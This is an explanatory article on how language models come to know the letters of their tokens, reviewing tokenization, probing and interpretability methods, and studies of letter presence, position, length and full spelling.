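# How language models know the spelling and characters of their tokens

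## What does a language model receive in place of letters?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, which learn by predicting what comes next in very large collections of writing. Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into chunks called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network receives only these numbers. A token often covers a whole word or a large part of one, so the network's input does not include the word's spelling.

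Even so, language models can name the first letter of a word, write words out letter by letter and wrap text at a fixed line width. They have also failed at tasks that look easier, most famously counting the r's in "strawberry". Even the largest models used to answer two, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. Explaining either the skill or the failure has to start with the tokenizer.

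### How text becomes tokens

The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 model splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The first token contains one r and the last contains two, but the model receives three numbers instead of the letters. Small changes to the text produce different numbers. With a capital S, the first token becomes "Str", and in full capitals the word ends in "B" and "ERRY". An opening bracket joins the letters after it to form "(str", while an apostrophe before the word separates the s from the rest, leaving "tr", "aw" and "berry". A leading space also changes the tokens, and most words in running text have one. Rabe and colleagues list sixteen such variants and count 22 distinct tokens among them, excluding plurals, misspellings and line breaks. The word "apple" has eleven entries in GPT-4's vocabulary. Nothing marks them as the same word, so the model has to learn the spelling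 many times.

These odd divisions come from how the vocabulary is built. A common method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to words. Their toy text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as a string of single characters with a mark (·) for its end. The procedure counts every adjacent pair of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. The pair e + s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, so the program merges whichever of the three it counted first.

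| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | "newest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· |

Five merges later, "newest" is a single symbol, while "widest", which is half as frequent, is still in four pieces. Real vocabularies grow the same way from far more text, and their size equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. To cut up new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" never occurs in the toy text, yet those eight merges turn it into "low" and "est·". Sato and Sasano (2026) found in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the order of the merges also leaves faint traces of spelling in the tokenized text. The tokenizers of the GPT family mark the space before a word instead of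 its end, so they treat "strawberry" with a space before it and "strawberry" without one as different strings.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) examines four models with vocabularies ranging from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. A model could avoid the problem by working on single characters instead, but its sequences would be several times longer and training would be correspondingly slower, so most developers have chosen tokens.

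### From one token to the next

In the vocabulary of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, " cheese" (with its leading space) is token 9891. The model uses this number only to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that is learned in training and is the same wherever " cheese" occurs. Small models use vectors with hundreds of entries, and large ones use vectors with tens of thousands. Any information the model has about the spelling of " cheese" at this stage must be in that row.

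The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this path as a residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, then transforms the vector at each position by itself. If h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the two parts, the vector after k layers is

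hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ).

The embedding therefore stays in the sum, and any information it holds about letters can persist into late layers unless some layer cancels it. After the last layer, a table called the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

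A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It can draw on anything that training has stored in the embeddings and layers and combine this with anything in the preceding text, performing many such operations in parallel. No operation in the network looks up the characters of token 9891, " cheese", so the layers can recover its three e's only if the model's weights hold some trace of them or the prompt supplies them.

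The forward pass also has a fixed length, because the layers run once, in order. If a procedure needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write some of them out, so that each new token joins the input of the next pass. For example, a model spelling out "token" in Hiraoka and Inui's set-up receives the letters it has already written, "t o", as input when it predicts "k", so each letter gets its own forward pass. A model that answers "how many r's?" with only a digit has one pass for the whole count.

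### The puzzle of the numbered room

*The “spelling miracle”* (Watkins, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. A reader sits in a room with unlimited time and a vast library of English, but every token in the library appears only as its number, from 0 to 50,256. The reader speaks English, understands what spelling is, and knows that 26 of the numbers stand for the capital letters and one for the hyphen, but not which ones. Given the number 9891, the reader must answer 34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36, the numbers for C-H-E-E-S-E, including the hyphens.

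GPT-3 began training with no knowledge of English or of what a letter is, yet it learned to spell many of its tokens. Watkins used a simple prompt, with "table" as the only worked example, to test a version of GPT-3 on about 60 percent of its vocabulary. The model spelled roughly 85 percent of those tokens correctly.

Language models do sometimes receive single letters. BPE begins with single characters, so each letter is also a token, and it appears in the input wherever the merges leave it alone. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "dictionary", which is a single token after a space but splits into "d" and "ictionary" without one. Some documents also put spaces between the letters of a word, as in "i s o t o p e", and the tokenizer then produces a separate token for each letter. Alphabetical lists provide indirect evidence of spelling,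 since neighbouring words tend to share their opening letters. Watkins names spaced-out words and alphabetical lists as possible clues, but concedes that an account built on them has huge gaps. They do show that the model has some evidence from which to infer spelling, though the evidence is scattered and the inference is hard.

### Instruments for looking inside

You can test whether a model can spell by asking it, but finding out where the spelling information is stored and how the model uses it requires access to its vectors. Researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact about a token from one of the model's vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald trained one for each letter of the alphabet. The probe for z received embeddings of tokens, half of them with a z and half without, and learned to distinguish the two groups while the embeddings stayed frozen.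 A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its weights define a direction in the vector space. A probe with hidden layers can also detect nonlinear patterns.

Two scores recur in this work. Accuracy is the share of right answers. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that really contain the letter, with recall, the share of tokens containing the letter that the probe flags:

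F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose that 100 tokens contain a z and 100 do not, and that the probe flags 90 tokens, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80, F1 is 0.84 and accuracy is 0.85. Papers often multiply these figures by 100. On that scale, random guessing scores about 50 for both F1 and accuracy on a balanced set like this one.

A high score may owe more to the probe than to the vectors, so experiments need controls. Kaushal and Mahowald held back about a fifth of the tokens for testing and kept forms of the same word together in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not succeed on "dictionaries" by having memorised "dictionary". They also trained the same kind of probe on random embeddings, which contain no information about letters, and its scores stayed near 50. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*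 (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a different check, in which a probe is also trained on random labels, which it can only memorise, and its accuracy on them is subtracted from its accuracy on the real task. Probes with hidden layers did poorly by this measure at commonly used settings. Token length can also raise scores, because a ten-letter token is far more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one, and a probe that detects only length will therefore beat chance. Sato and Sasano controlled for this by matching the lengths of the two groups.

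Even a probe that passes all of these checks doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The probe is trained separately, on vectors the model has already produced and for a task the experimenter chose. As Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, the model's own predictions don't affect the probe's score. A letter could be readable from an embedding as a by-product of something else, such as the word's grammatical role, and every later layer could ignore it. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property from models whose training task gave them no use for it. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be there in a form too complex for the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses that need to be tested by intervening in the model.

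In ablation, the crudest of these tests, experimenters remove a component's contribution and see what changes in the output. They can replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, or subtract only the part of a vector h that lies along a probe's direction w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. If the model then fails to name first letters, it probably relied on that direction, provided the subtraction did no wider damage. If nothing changes, the model may have used a second copy of the information.

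Activation patching replaces a model's internal vector instead of deleting it. In one example (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an internal vector. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the saved vector at the same place. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the vector carried information about which landmark the sentence names. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test isolates that difference, but its result holds only for prompts of that kind.

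The logit lens is a quick way to read the residual stream at a middle layer. It applies the unembedding matrix to that layer's vector as if it were the final one and ranks the tokens by score, so one can track the rank of the letter "c" from layer to layer. Middle layers may hold information in a format that the unembedding matrix does not fit, so a low rank is weak evidence that the letter is missing. A high rank, like a probe's success, shows only that the letter can be read from the vector, not that the model uses it.

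All of these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, or at least where. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to let the categories come out of the data. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors from a large stock of units, called latents, of which only a few may be active at a time. In the standard version described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises

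‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, z the list of latent activations, and λ the price of activity. Each latent has one direction that it detects and one that it writes into the reconstruction. Researchers label it by looking at the text on which it is active, so a latent that responds to "snake", "sugar" and "seven" might get the label "starts with s". The training objective contains only reconstruction and sparsity, though, and no term that rewards a latent for responding to every word that starts with s.

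## What can be read about a token's letters from its embedding?

Before the first layer runs, any information a model has about a token's spelling must be in the token's embedding, so many researchers have started there. They have tried to read from it whether the token contains a given letter, which letter is at a given position, how many letters there are, or the whole spelling in order. Embeddings hold a good deal of information about which letters a token contains and much less about their order. Papers that report "character-level information" often mean only information about which letters a token contains.

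### Which letters a token contains

The evidence is best for letter presence. In the main experiment, Kaushal and Mahowald trained letter probes with hidden layers, 26 for each model, on the embeddings of several models and on random vectors. Apart from marks such as the leading space, the tokens contained only English letters, and "Cat" counted as containing a c just as "cat" did.

The models differ in kind. GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-J predict the next token. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in blanked-out tokens in the middle of a text. GloVe is an older technique that gives each word one vector, based on which words occur near each other, and has no layers on top. The paper gives these F1 scores, averaged over five splits:

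| Embeddings | F1 | F1 with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| GloVe (300 entries) | 67.6 | 49.6 |

These figures are almost certainly not averages over all 26 letters, although the paper describes them that way. Sato and Sasano repeated the test on GPT-J, GPT-2 and uncased BERT and got lower scores for each. In a footnote, they explain the difference by pointing out that the published figures match the original graph of per-letter scores only at the letter z.

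The text of the original paper supports them. It gives GPT-J scores between 83 and 86 for u, a, o and e, and lists j, w, x, q and z as the letters that score above 93. Even if the four vowels all scored 86 and the remaining 17 letters all scored 93, the five rare letters would have to average 102 to bring the overall average to 93.7, which is impossible. Sato and Sasano did not rerun RoBERTa or GloVe, but those rows presumably have the same problem.

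With all letters included, Sato and Sasano measured an accuracy of 88.0 percent for GPT-J, 79.4 for GPT-2 and 69.1 for uncased BERT. They pooled the letters, so common letters count for more because they have more test tokens. The common vowels are also the hardest, so giving every letter equal weight would probably raise GPT-J's average somewhat above 88 percent. The main finding still holds after the correction, since all three models are far above the 50 percent that guessing would give and their order is the same as before.

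Oddly, rare letters are the easier ones to detect, and Sato and Sasano note that they did not examine why. Grammar explains some of what the probes pick up. The y probe was most confident about "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically", which all share an adverb ending. But probes that received only grammatical labels did far worse than probes on GPT-J's embeddings, so endings can't fully explain the results.

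Kaushal and Mahowald also broke down GPT-J's results by letter position, token frequency and token length. The probes found 95.2 percent of letters in first position and 94.5 percent in second position. (These figures are recall, so they leave out false alarms.) First letters would stand out more if alphabetical word lists were the main source of the information. The probes were still above chance for letters ten or more places into a token. Rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier than frequent ones, although that trend is at the edge of statistical significance. One would expect the opposite if the model had memorised common words from texts that spell them out. Short tokens were easier than long ones.

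The result also holds for other scripts. On the embeddings of Multilingual BART, one model trained on many languages, the same kind of probe reached an F1 of 81.4 for Cyrillic, 81.0 for English letters, 78.6 for Devanagari and 76.4 for Arabic, while random vectors gave between 39 and 52. These figures are less reliable than the earlier English results because Kaushal and Mahowald could not keep forms of the same word together here, and the Arabic score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. I would not draw conclusions from the ranking of the scripts.

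### How much of the score comes from token length

Some of a probe's success may come from token length alone, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Embeddings carry information about length, if only because short tokens tend to be common function words and an embedding reflects how a word is used.

To measure what this shortcut is worth, Sato and Sasano ran the test with and without matched lengths on three public models and on two small ones that they had trained themselves, nanoGPT and BERT-Tiny:

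| Model | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| nanoGPT | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| BERT-Tiny | 63.3 | 60.8 |

Matching lowers each model's score by two to four points, which is between a tenth and a fifth of its margin over chance. The earlier scores were therefore slightly inflated, but most of the signal concerns letters.

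A bigger qualification is that accuracy falls as tokens get longer. Sato and Sasano split nanoGPT's test tokens by length and found that, with lengths matched, accuracy was 80.4 percent for tokens of up to three letters, 71.9 for four, 66.7 for five, 63.9 for six and 62.3 for seven or more. Tokens in the longest group make up 43 percent of the vocabulary. For a word like "dictionary", then, guessing whether it contains a given letter from nanoGPT's embedding is only modestly better than a coin toss. The decline may well be gentler in GPT-J, whose overall score is much higher.

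### Substrings

A harder task is to tell from embeddings whether a token contains a particular string. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe on the GPT-J embeddings of pairs of tokens, such as "ome" and "some", to decide whether the first occurs inside the second. For every true pair, they added a false pair whose first token had the same length. The probe reached an F1 of 86.6.

Random vectors, however, reached 70.0 on the same test, because some strings appear inside other tokens more often than others. Without any information about spelling, a probe can learn that the answer is usually yes for "en" but not for "emies". The trained embeddings therefore contribute only about 17 of the roughly 37 points by which the probe beats chance.

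Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, got results that look much better. Their substring probes scored above 98 on the embeddings of every model they tried, including Word2Vec (99.7), another older technique without layers, and Meta's LLaMA 2 (99.9). They conclude that substring information is relatively easy to acquire.

The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained their probes on equal numbers of true and false pairs but tested them on all possible pairs, almost all of which are false because a randomly chosen token rarely occurs inside another. They also used a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. If one pair in a thousand were true, a probe that always predicted "false" would score 99.85. Their probes may have done better than always predicting "false", but a measure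 that gives Word2Vec and LLaMA 2 nearly the same score is of little use for finding out. The balanced test on GPT-J is better evidence.

In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning instead of probes. They briefly fine-tuned each of four Pythia models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether "dr" is inside "drink". The models share a tokenizer and training text and range from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The training questions came from only 200 words, so that the models would learn the format and not the spelling. No training word began with a, h, o or v, yet scores on word beginnings with those letters were at most four points lower. Models with random weights, given the same fine-tuning, did no better than always answering yes.

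This test uses the whole model, so its scores don't measure how much spelling information the embedding holds, but they do show which strings are hard. Overall F1 rose with model size from 0.62 to 0.83. For single letters in words without prefixes or suffixes, the largest model scored 0.97 at the start of the word but only 0.77 in the middle and 0.79 at the end.

That gap is much wider than the one Kaushal and Mahowald found between positions, probably because Ciaccio and colleagues marked strings that came from the start or end of a word, so the model had to place the letter as well as detect it. Models also did better on meaningful parts of words than on arbitrary ones. In words with a prefix or suffix, the largest model scored 0.91 on roots in the middle of the word and 0.76 on other strings in that position.

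Ciaccio and colleagues excluded the easy cases in which the string in question was already one of the word's tokens. Even so, for meaningful parts, words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens were easier than words that form a single token. The splits provide some information about the spelling, while for a single-token word the model has to rely on what it has stored.

### Where the letters stand

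Hiraoka and Okazaki tested whether embeddings encode the order of letters by training a separate probe for each position from the first character to the tenth. The probes predicted the right character 51 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, 40 percent for cased BERT and 19 percent for GloVe. Accuracy on LLaMA 2 fell to 42 percent for positions counted from the end of the token. The same kind of probe reached 84 percent on whole words in CANINE, a model that takes characters as input.

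The averages combine fairly good accuracy near the start of a token with poor accuracy further in, where it drops below half. Hiraoka and Inui later found the same decline in newer models, and in three of them accuracy for the first letter was over 80 percent. Naming the right character half the time, out of at least 26 candidates, takes a good deal of information about position, though far less than spelling the token would. Hiraoka and Okazaki's conclusion that embeddings contain no knowledge of which characters stand where is therefore too strong.

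The widest survey of recent models, *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined 16 open models from seven families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers put each word into a sentence that doesn't ask about spelling (the word "cat" appears in this sentence) and applied linear probes to the word's own tokens, at the embedding and at eleven later points in the network. They tested whether the probes could identify the first, last or most frequent letter of words that weren't in the probes' training set.

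Acharya and colleagues compared the probes not with chance but with the best guess from predictors that receive only the word's length and an unordered list of its letters. Such a predictor gets the last letter right 55 percent of the time, so a probe needs information beyond which letters the word contains to beat it. The probes beat this baseline in all 16 models and for all three properties, by an average of 31 points for the last letter and 51 for the first. Before any layer had run, the probes already had 73 percent of this lead for the last letter, 82 percent for the most frequent letter, and a little over half for the first letter.

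Acharya and colleagues themselves raise a serious reservation about those shares. They kept test words out of the training set, but not the tokens in those words. If the tokenizer splits a test word so that it ends in "ing", the probe may already have been trained on other words ending in that token and learned to associate it with a final g. A correct answer would then depend on having seen the token before, not on reading letters from an unfamiliar vector. This matters most for the last letter at the embedding, and measuring how much it matters would require splitting the training and test data by token.

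The embeddings of larger models did not reliably contain more information about letters. Across the 16 models, the correlation between size and the margin over the baseline was −0.16 for the first letter and 0.47 for the last, neither of which is statistically significant. Kaushal and Mahowald had concluded that larger models do better, but their models also differed in tokenizer, training text and training task. RoBERTa and GPT-2 scored higher than BERT despite being about the same size. In the Pythia models, which share a tokenizer and training text, performance improves with size, but that test also involves the layers. Size may affect how the layers use the letters more than it affects what the embedding contains.

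### How many letters there are

A token's length can be read fairly accurately from some embeddings. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained a probe to predict how many characters a token has. On LLaMA 2's embeddings, the mean squared error was 0.35, a typical error of about 0.6 characters, and the F1 was 75 after rounding to whole numbers. On cased BERT's, the typical error was 1.2 characters and the F1 was 42. On Word2Vec's, the typical error was about three characters, so these older vectors contain little information about length.

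Acharya and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In their 16 models, a linear probe on a word's tokens predicted the word's length no better than the baseline. But their baseline received the word's set of letters, which already gives some information about length, since a word with eight different letters can't be short. Their probe was also limited to linear relationships, and for a word of several tokens it read either the last token or an average, neither of which necessarily contains the length of the whole word. Hiraoka and Okazaki tested single tokens with a nonlinear probe and had no such baseline. Both results can be true. A token's embedding contains its length, but perhaps not in a simple form or separately from its letters.

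A model can also encode a word's length internally and still give the wrong answer when asked for it. When Hiraoka and Okazaki prompted the chat version of LLaMA 2 to state the number of characters in common words, its F1 was 21. A probe on the same model's internal vectors for whole words, taken after the layers had run, scored 46. The scores are only roughly comparable because the word lists differed, though the prompted model had the easier list.

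Probes for letter counts have so far revealed more about the layers than about the embedding. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), a linear probe for letter counts in Qwen2.5-7B scored low at the embedding layer. This is unsurprising because the probe read only the last token of each string, which at that stage contains nothing from the tokens before it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could read the counts of most letters with high accuracy by the middle layers of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

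### Spelling a whole token from its vector

Of all these tests, full spelling is the most demanding. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to write out a token's characters when given nothing but its embedding e. For a token with characters w₁ to wₙ, the network learns the probabilities in

P(w₁ … wₙ | e) = P(w₁ | e) × P(w₂ | e, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | e, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

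For "cats", it learns to produce c from the vector, then a from the vector and c, and so on. In training it receives the correct earlier letters, but in testing it continues from the letters it has produced, so one early mistake can make later letters wrong too. An exact match requires every character to be right, including capitals and the leading space.

Itzhak and Levy held back 1,000 tokens for testing and trained the network on 32,000 others. Because a network trained on "dog" might easily spell "dogs", they repeated the experiment after removing from the training set the 20 tokens with the most similar embeddings to each test token, and again after also removing all forms of the same word. The table gives the percentage of test tokens spelled exactly, averaged over ten splits. AraBERT is an Arabic model.

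| Removed from training | RoBERTa-Large | GPT-2 Medium | AraBERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tokens only | 31.8 | 32.9 | 40.9 |
| Also their nearest neighbours | 18.2 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| Also other forms of the same word | 17.7 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Control: random vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's best-known claim is that these embeddings contain enough information to spell "up to a third of the vocabulary". This claim, based on the first row, means that a separate network trained on the spellings of 32,000 tokens can spell about a third of the tokens it has not seen. It doesn't mean that GPT-2 itself can spell a third of its tokens. When close relatives are removed from the training set, the share is closer to a sixth. I think a sixth is the fairer measure of how much spelling information an embedding itself contains, although the strict filter also removes many legitimate training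 examples.

The errors show that the vectors contain partial information about spelling. With the strictest filter, " break" came out as " breach", " Reed" as " Redd" and " metals" as " metrys". "CLOSE" became "DEFIC", which matches its length and capitalization but shares only two letters with it. Most of the errors that Itzhak and Levy examined overlapped heavily with the correct spelling, often at the beginning. On a more lenient score that counts shared runs of characters, GPT-2 scored 35 under the same filter, against 7 for random vectors. One weakness of the method is that the network learns what English words look like, so it can complete a plausible word from a few letters, as it perhaps did with " breach". Some of its exact matches may be partly due to this.

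Length matters even more for spelling than for letter presence. The network correctly spelled most RoBERTa tokens of two to four characters without a filter, but hardly any of six or more with the nearest neighbours removed. It spelled frequent tokens better than rare ones, the opposite of the slight trend in GPT-J's letter-presence scores. Itzhak and Levy note that frequent tokens are also shorter, and they could not separate the two effects.

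Two comparisons help to judge whether a score of a sixth is low because the spelling is missing or because the network can't extract it. CharacterBERT is a variant of BERT that computes each word's vector from its characters. On whole words with the strict filter, the network spelled only 12.9 percent correctly from CharacterBERT's vectors, compared with 9.9 percent for RoBERTa-Base and 1.6 percent for GloVe. So a vector computed from a word's letters can still give a low score. But when Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings specifically to hold spellings, a fresh copy of the network spelled 93.5 percent of unseen tokens correctly. The method therefore works when embeddings hold the spelling in a convenient form, but ordinary training evidently doesn't store it that way.

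Whole models spell far better than these probes. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) found that sufficiently large models without access to characters can spell almost perfectly, a result they named the "spelling miracle". GPT-3 scored roughly 85 percent in Watkins's test. The difference must come from the layers, which either store more spelling information or extract more from the embedding than the probes can.

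Itzhak and Levy also tried giving a model spelling information before training. They started one copy of RoBERTa-Large with embeddings trained to encode spelling and another with random embeddings, then trained both on English Wikipedia for a day. After the first 1,000 of about 16,000 updates, their prediction errors on unseen text never differed by more than 0.01. Either the first 1,000 updates of ordinary training are enough to learn the spelling needed to fill in missing words, or that task requires very little knowledge of spelling.

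## How can training teach spelling without showing letters?

Ordinary text rarely mentions that "cat" contains a c, so a model must learn most spelling indirectly. Some letters correlate with a grammatical role or a meaning. The places where the tokenizer splits text also carry information about a word's letters, and a few kinds of document spell words out. Experiments on small models show that models learn something about letters from grammar and the tokenizer's splits, and probably from meaning too. The contribution of documents that spell words out is mostly conjecture.

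### Grammar and meaning

About 12 percent of English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, because many end in "ly". A model has to learn which tokens behave like adverbs in order to predict the next word, and that alone is enough to infer that those tokens probably contain a y. Kaushal and Mahowald, who report these figures, measured how well such clues predict letters by training their letter probes on grammatical labels instead of embeddings.

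Some of the labels came from spaCy, a text-analysis program that assigns each word a part of speech and marks the names of people, places and so on. Because spaCy works on whole words and many tokens are fragments, Kaushal and Mahowald also trained a tagger of their own, which reads a token's GPT-J embedding and outputs a probability for each label. The probes got these F1 scores:

| Input to the probe | All letters | s | y | q |
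|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy labels | 52.3 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 43.8 |
| Labels from the GPT-J tagger | 61.2 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 53.5 |
| Control: random labels | 49.7 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.3 |

The labels help most with letters that mark grammatical endings, such as the s of plural nouns. Overall they contribute little, since probes on the GPT-J embeddings themselves scored at least 83 for every letter. Even the score of 61.2 may overstate grammar's contribution, because the custom tagger calculates its 50 probabilities from the embedding, so they may also carry letter information unrelated to grammar.

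Watkins illustrates the limits of such clues with the token "Phoenix", which GPT-3 can spell. GPT-3 associates it with an American city and a mythical bird. "Ph", "oe" and "ix" appear in classical names like "Phoebe" and "Felix", but it is hard to see how such associations could yield the whole spelling.

Still, sound and meaning are somewhat related in English. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all have to do with sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" with holding. Spelling mistakes also suggest that models use meaning to spell. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu and colleagues trained image generators to draw signs with a given word on them. Generators that received the word through T5, a model that reads tokens, sometimes wrote "fighted" instead of "fought". On 23 common irregular verbs, they added a wrong -ed ending in 11 percent of images. Generators that used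 ByT5, which reads text byte by byte, never made this mistake. T5's vectors for "fought" apparently conveyed the verb and its tense better than they conveyed its letters.

Sato and Sasano tested the link between form and meaning by training nanoGPT, a small next-token model, from scratch on ordinary web text and on two altered versions that break the link. In one version, a fixed random string replaces each vocabulary item, so "she dreams she is dreaming" becomes "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". This preserves grammar and sentence meaning, because "wij" appears wherever "she" did, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look alike. In the other version, new random letters replace the original ones each time, so the two occurrences of "she" become "xwe" and "dmj". Sato and Sasano trained on each version twice, once with a BPE tokenizer and once with whole words as tokens, and then probed the embeddings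 for letter presence, where chance accuracy is 50 percent.

| Training text | Accuracy with BPE tokens | Accuracy with whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each token replaced by a fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Letters scrambled at random | 58.2 | 50.0 |

When every word is a single token, the tokenizer never splits words, so splits can't provide information about their letters. The embeddings still reached 61.2 percent on normal text, but fell to chance when a substitution removed the link between a word's form and its meaning. Sato and Sasano conclude that associations between form and meaning are a strong source of letter information. That is plausible, but the substitution also destroys every rhyme, alphabetical list and spelled-out word in the text, which could explain part of the 11-point drop.

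They then tried to find out which associations matter. In one test, they split the tokens by the letter before the target letter, so a probe for l might train on words like "slip" and then have to find the l in words like "glad". Accuracy dropped from 61.2 to 57.3 percent, or to 57.8 percent when they split by the following letter instead. The probes evidently relied partly on shared letter pairs. It is less clear whether words with the same pair have similar embeddings because of their meaning, since "ly" is also a grammatical ending.

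Another test removed grammatical endings from the training text. Lemmatization, which turns "walked" into "walk", lowered accuracy to 58.2 percent. Stemming, which also strips endings like "-ful" and "-tion", lowered it to 57.3 percent. The paper compares these scores with the 61.2 percent for whole words. Those drops of three to four points are small, but the whole-word score was only 11 points above chance. The right baseline is unclear, because the paper also describes training a BPE tokenizer for this test. If the test used BPE tokens, the fair comparison is with 66.7 percent, and the drops are 8.5 and 9.4 points.

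### What the tokenizer's cuts reveal

Sato and Sasano expected about 50 percent on scrambled text, which has no real words, grammar or spelling rules, but nanoGPT reached 58.2 percent with BPE tokens. The information comes from the order of the tokenizer's merges, which determines where the tokenizer splits a word.

Their example is the string "abcd" after a space, written here as "_abcd". The tokenizer has merges for b + c and for c + d, but it can apply only one of them, because both need the c. The result depends on which of the two ranks higher in its list:

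| Step | If b + c ranks higher | If c + d ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Start | _ a b c d | _ a b c d |
| Merge _ + a | _a b c d | _a b c d |
| Merge the higher-ranked pair | _a bc d | _a b cd |
| Apply the next merge that fits | _a bcd | _ab cd |

The same letters therefore become either "_a" and "bcd" or "_ab" and "cd". NanoGPT receives only the numbers of these tokens, but their letters now affect which tokens appear next to each other. If the merge b + c ranks high, the tokenizer usually joins a b to a following c, so tokens that end in b rarely come right before tokens that start with c. This is true of all tokens ending in b, whatever their other letters, so giving their representations something in common can help the model predict the next token. A probe can detect that common element even though the model never received the letter b.

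To check this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose 36,556 tokens are every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space. They shuffled the order of its merges and used it on scrambled text. Accuracy was 62.4 percent. They then replaced each token in the tokenized text with a random one of the same length, keeping leading spaces where they were. This removed any relationship between neighbouring tokens, and accuracy fell to 50.1 percent.

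The results by letter position also fit the explanation. In tokens that start a word, the probes did no better than chance on the first letter (49.8 percent) but reached 90.6 percent on the third, which is next to the cut. Tokens from inside a word have a cut on their left and often on their right, and their first and third letters (73.8 and 72.5 percent) were easier than their second (61.2 percent). Sato and Sasano also counted the letter pairs split by cuts and found that pairs with a low merge rank were split more often.

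The fixed random strings led to a lower score than scrambled letters, 53.8 versus 58.2 percent, although both used BPE. A likely reason is that the tokenizer always splits a fixed string the same way, so the text contains fewer combinations of neighbouring tokens to learn from.

In real English, spelling rules add to what neighbouring tokens reveal. The first part of a word limits what can come next: "ck" hardly ever starts a word and tends to follow a short vowel, as in "pocket", and "tch" and "dge" follow similar rules. To study these rules separately from merge order, Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT on normal text with a tokenizer that cuts every three letters, so that " enterprise" becomes "_ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probes on tokens from inside a word were right 80.3 percent of the time, while probes on tokens that start a word were at chance (50.1 percent). Sato and Sasano attribute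 the 30-point gap to spelling rules, because the first token of a word has no earlier part to limit it.

For comparison, they tested their BPE tokenizer only on tokens of up to three letters. It gave 86.2 percent inside words and 75.3 percent at the start. They attribute the 25-point improvement at the start of words to merge order.

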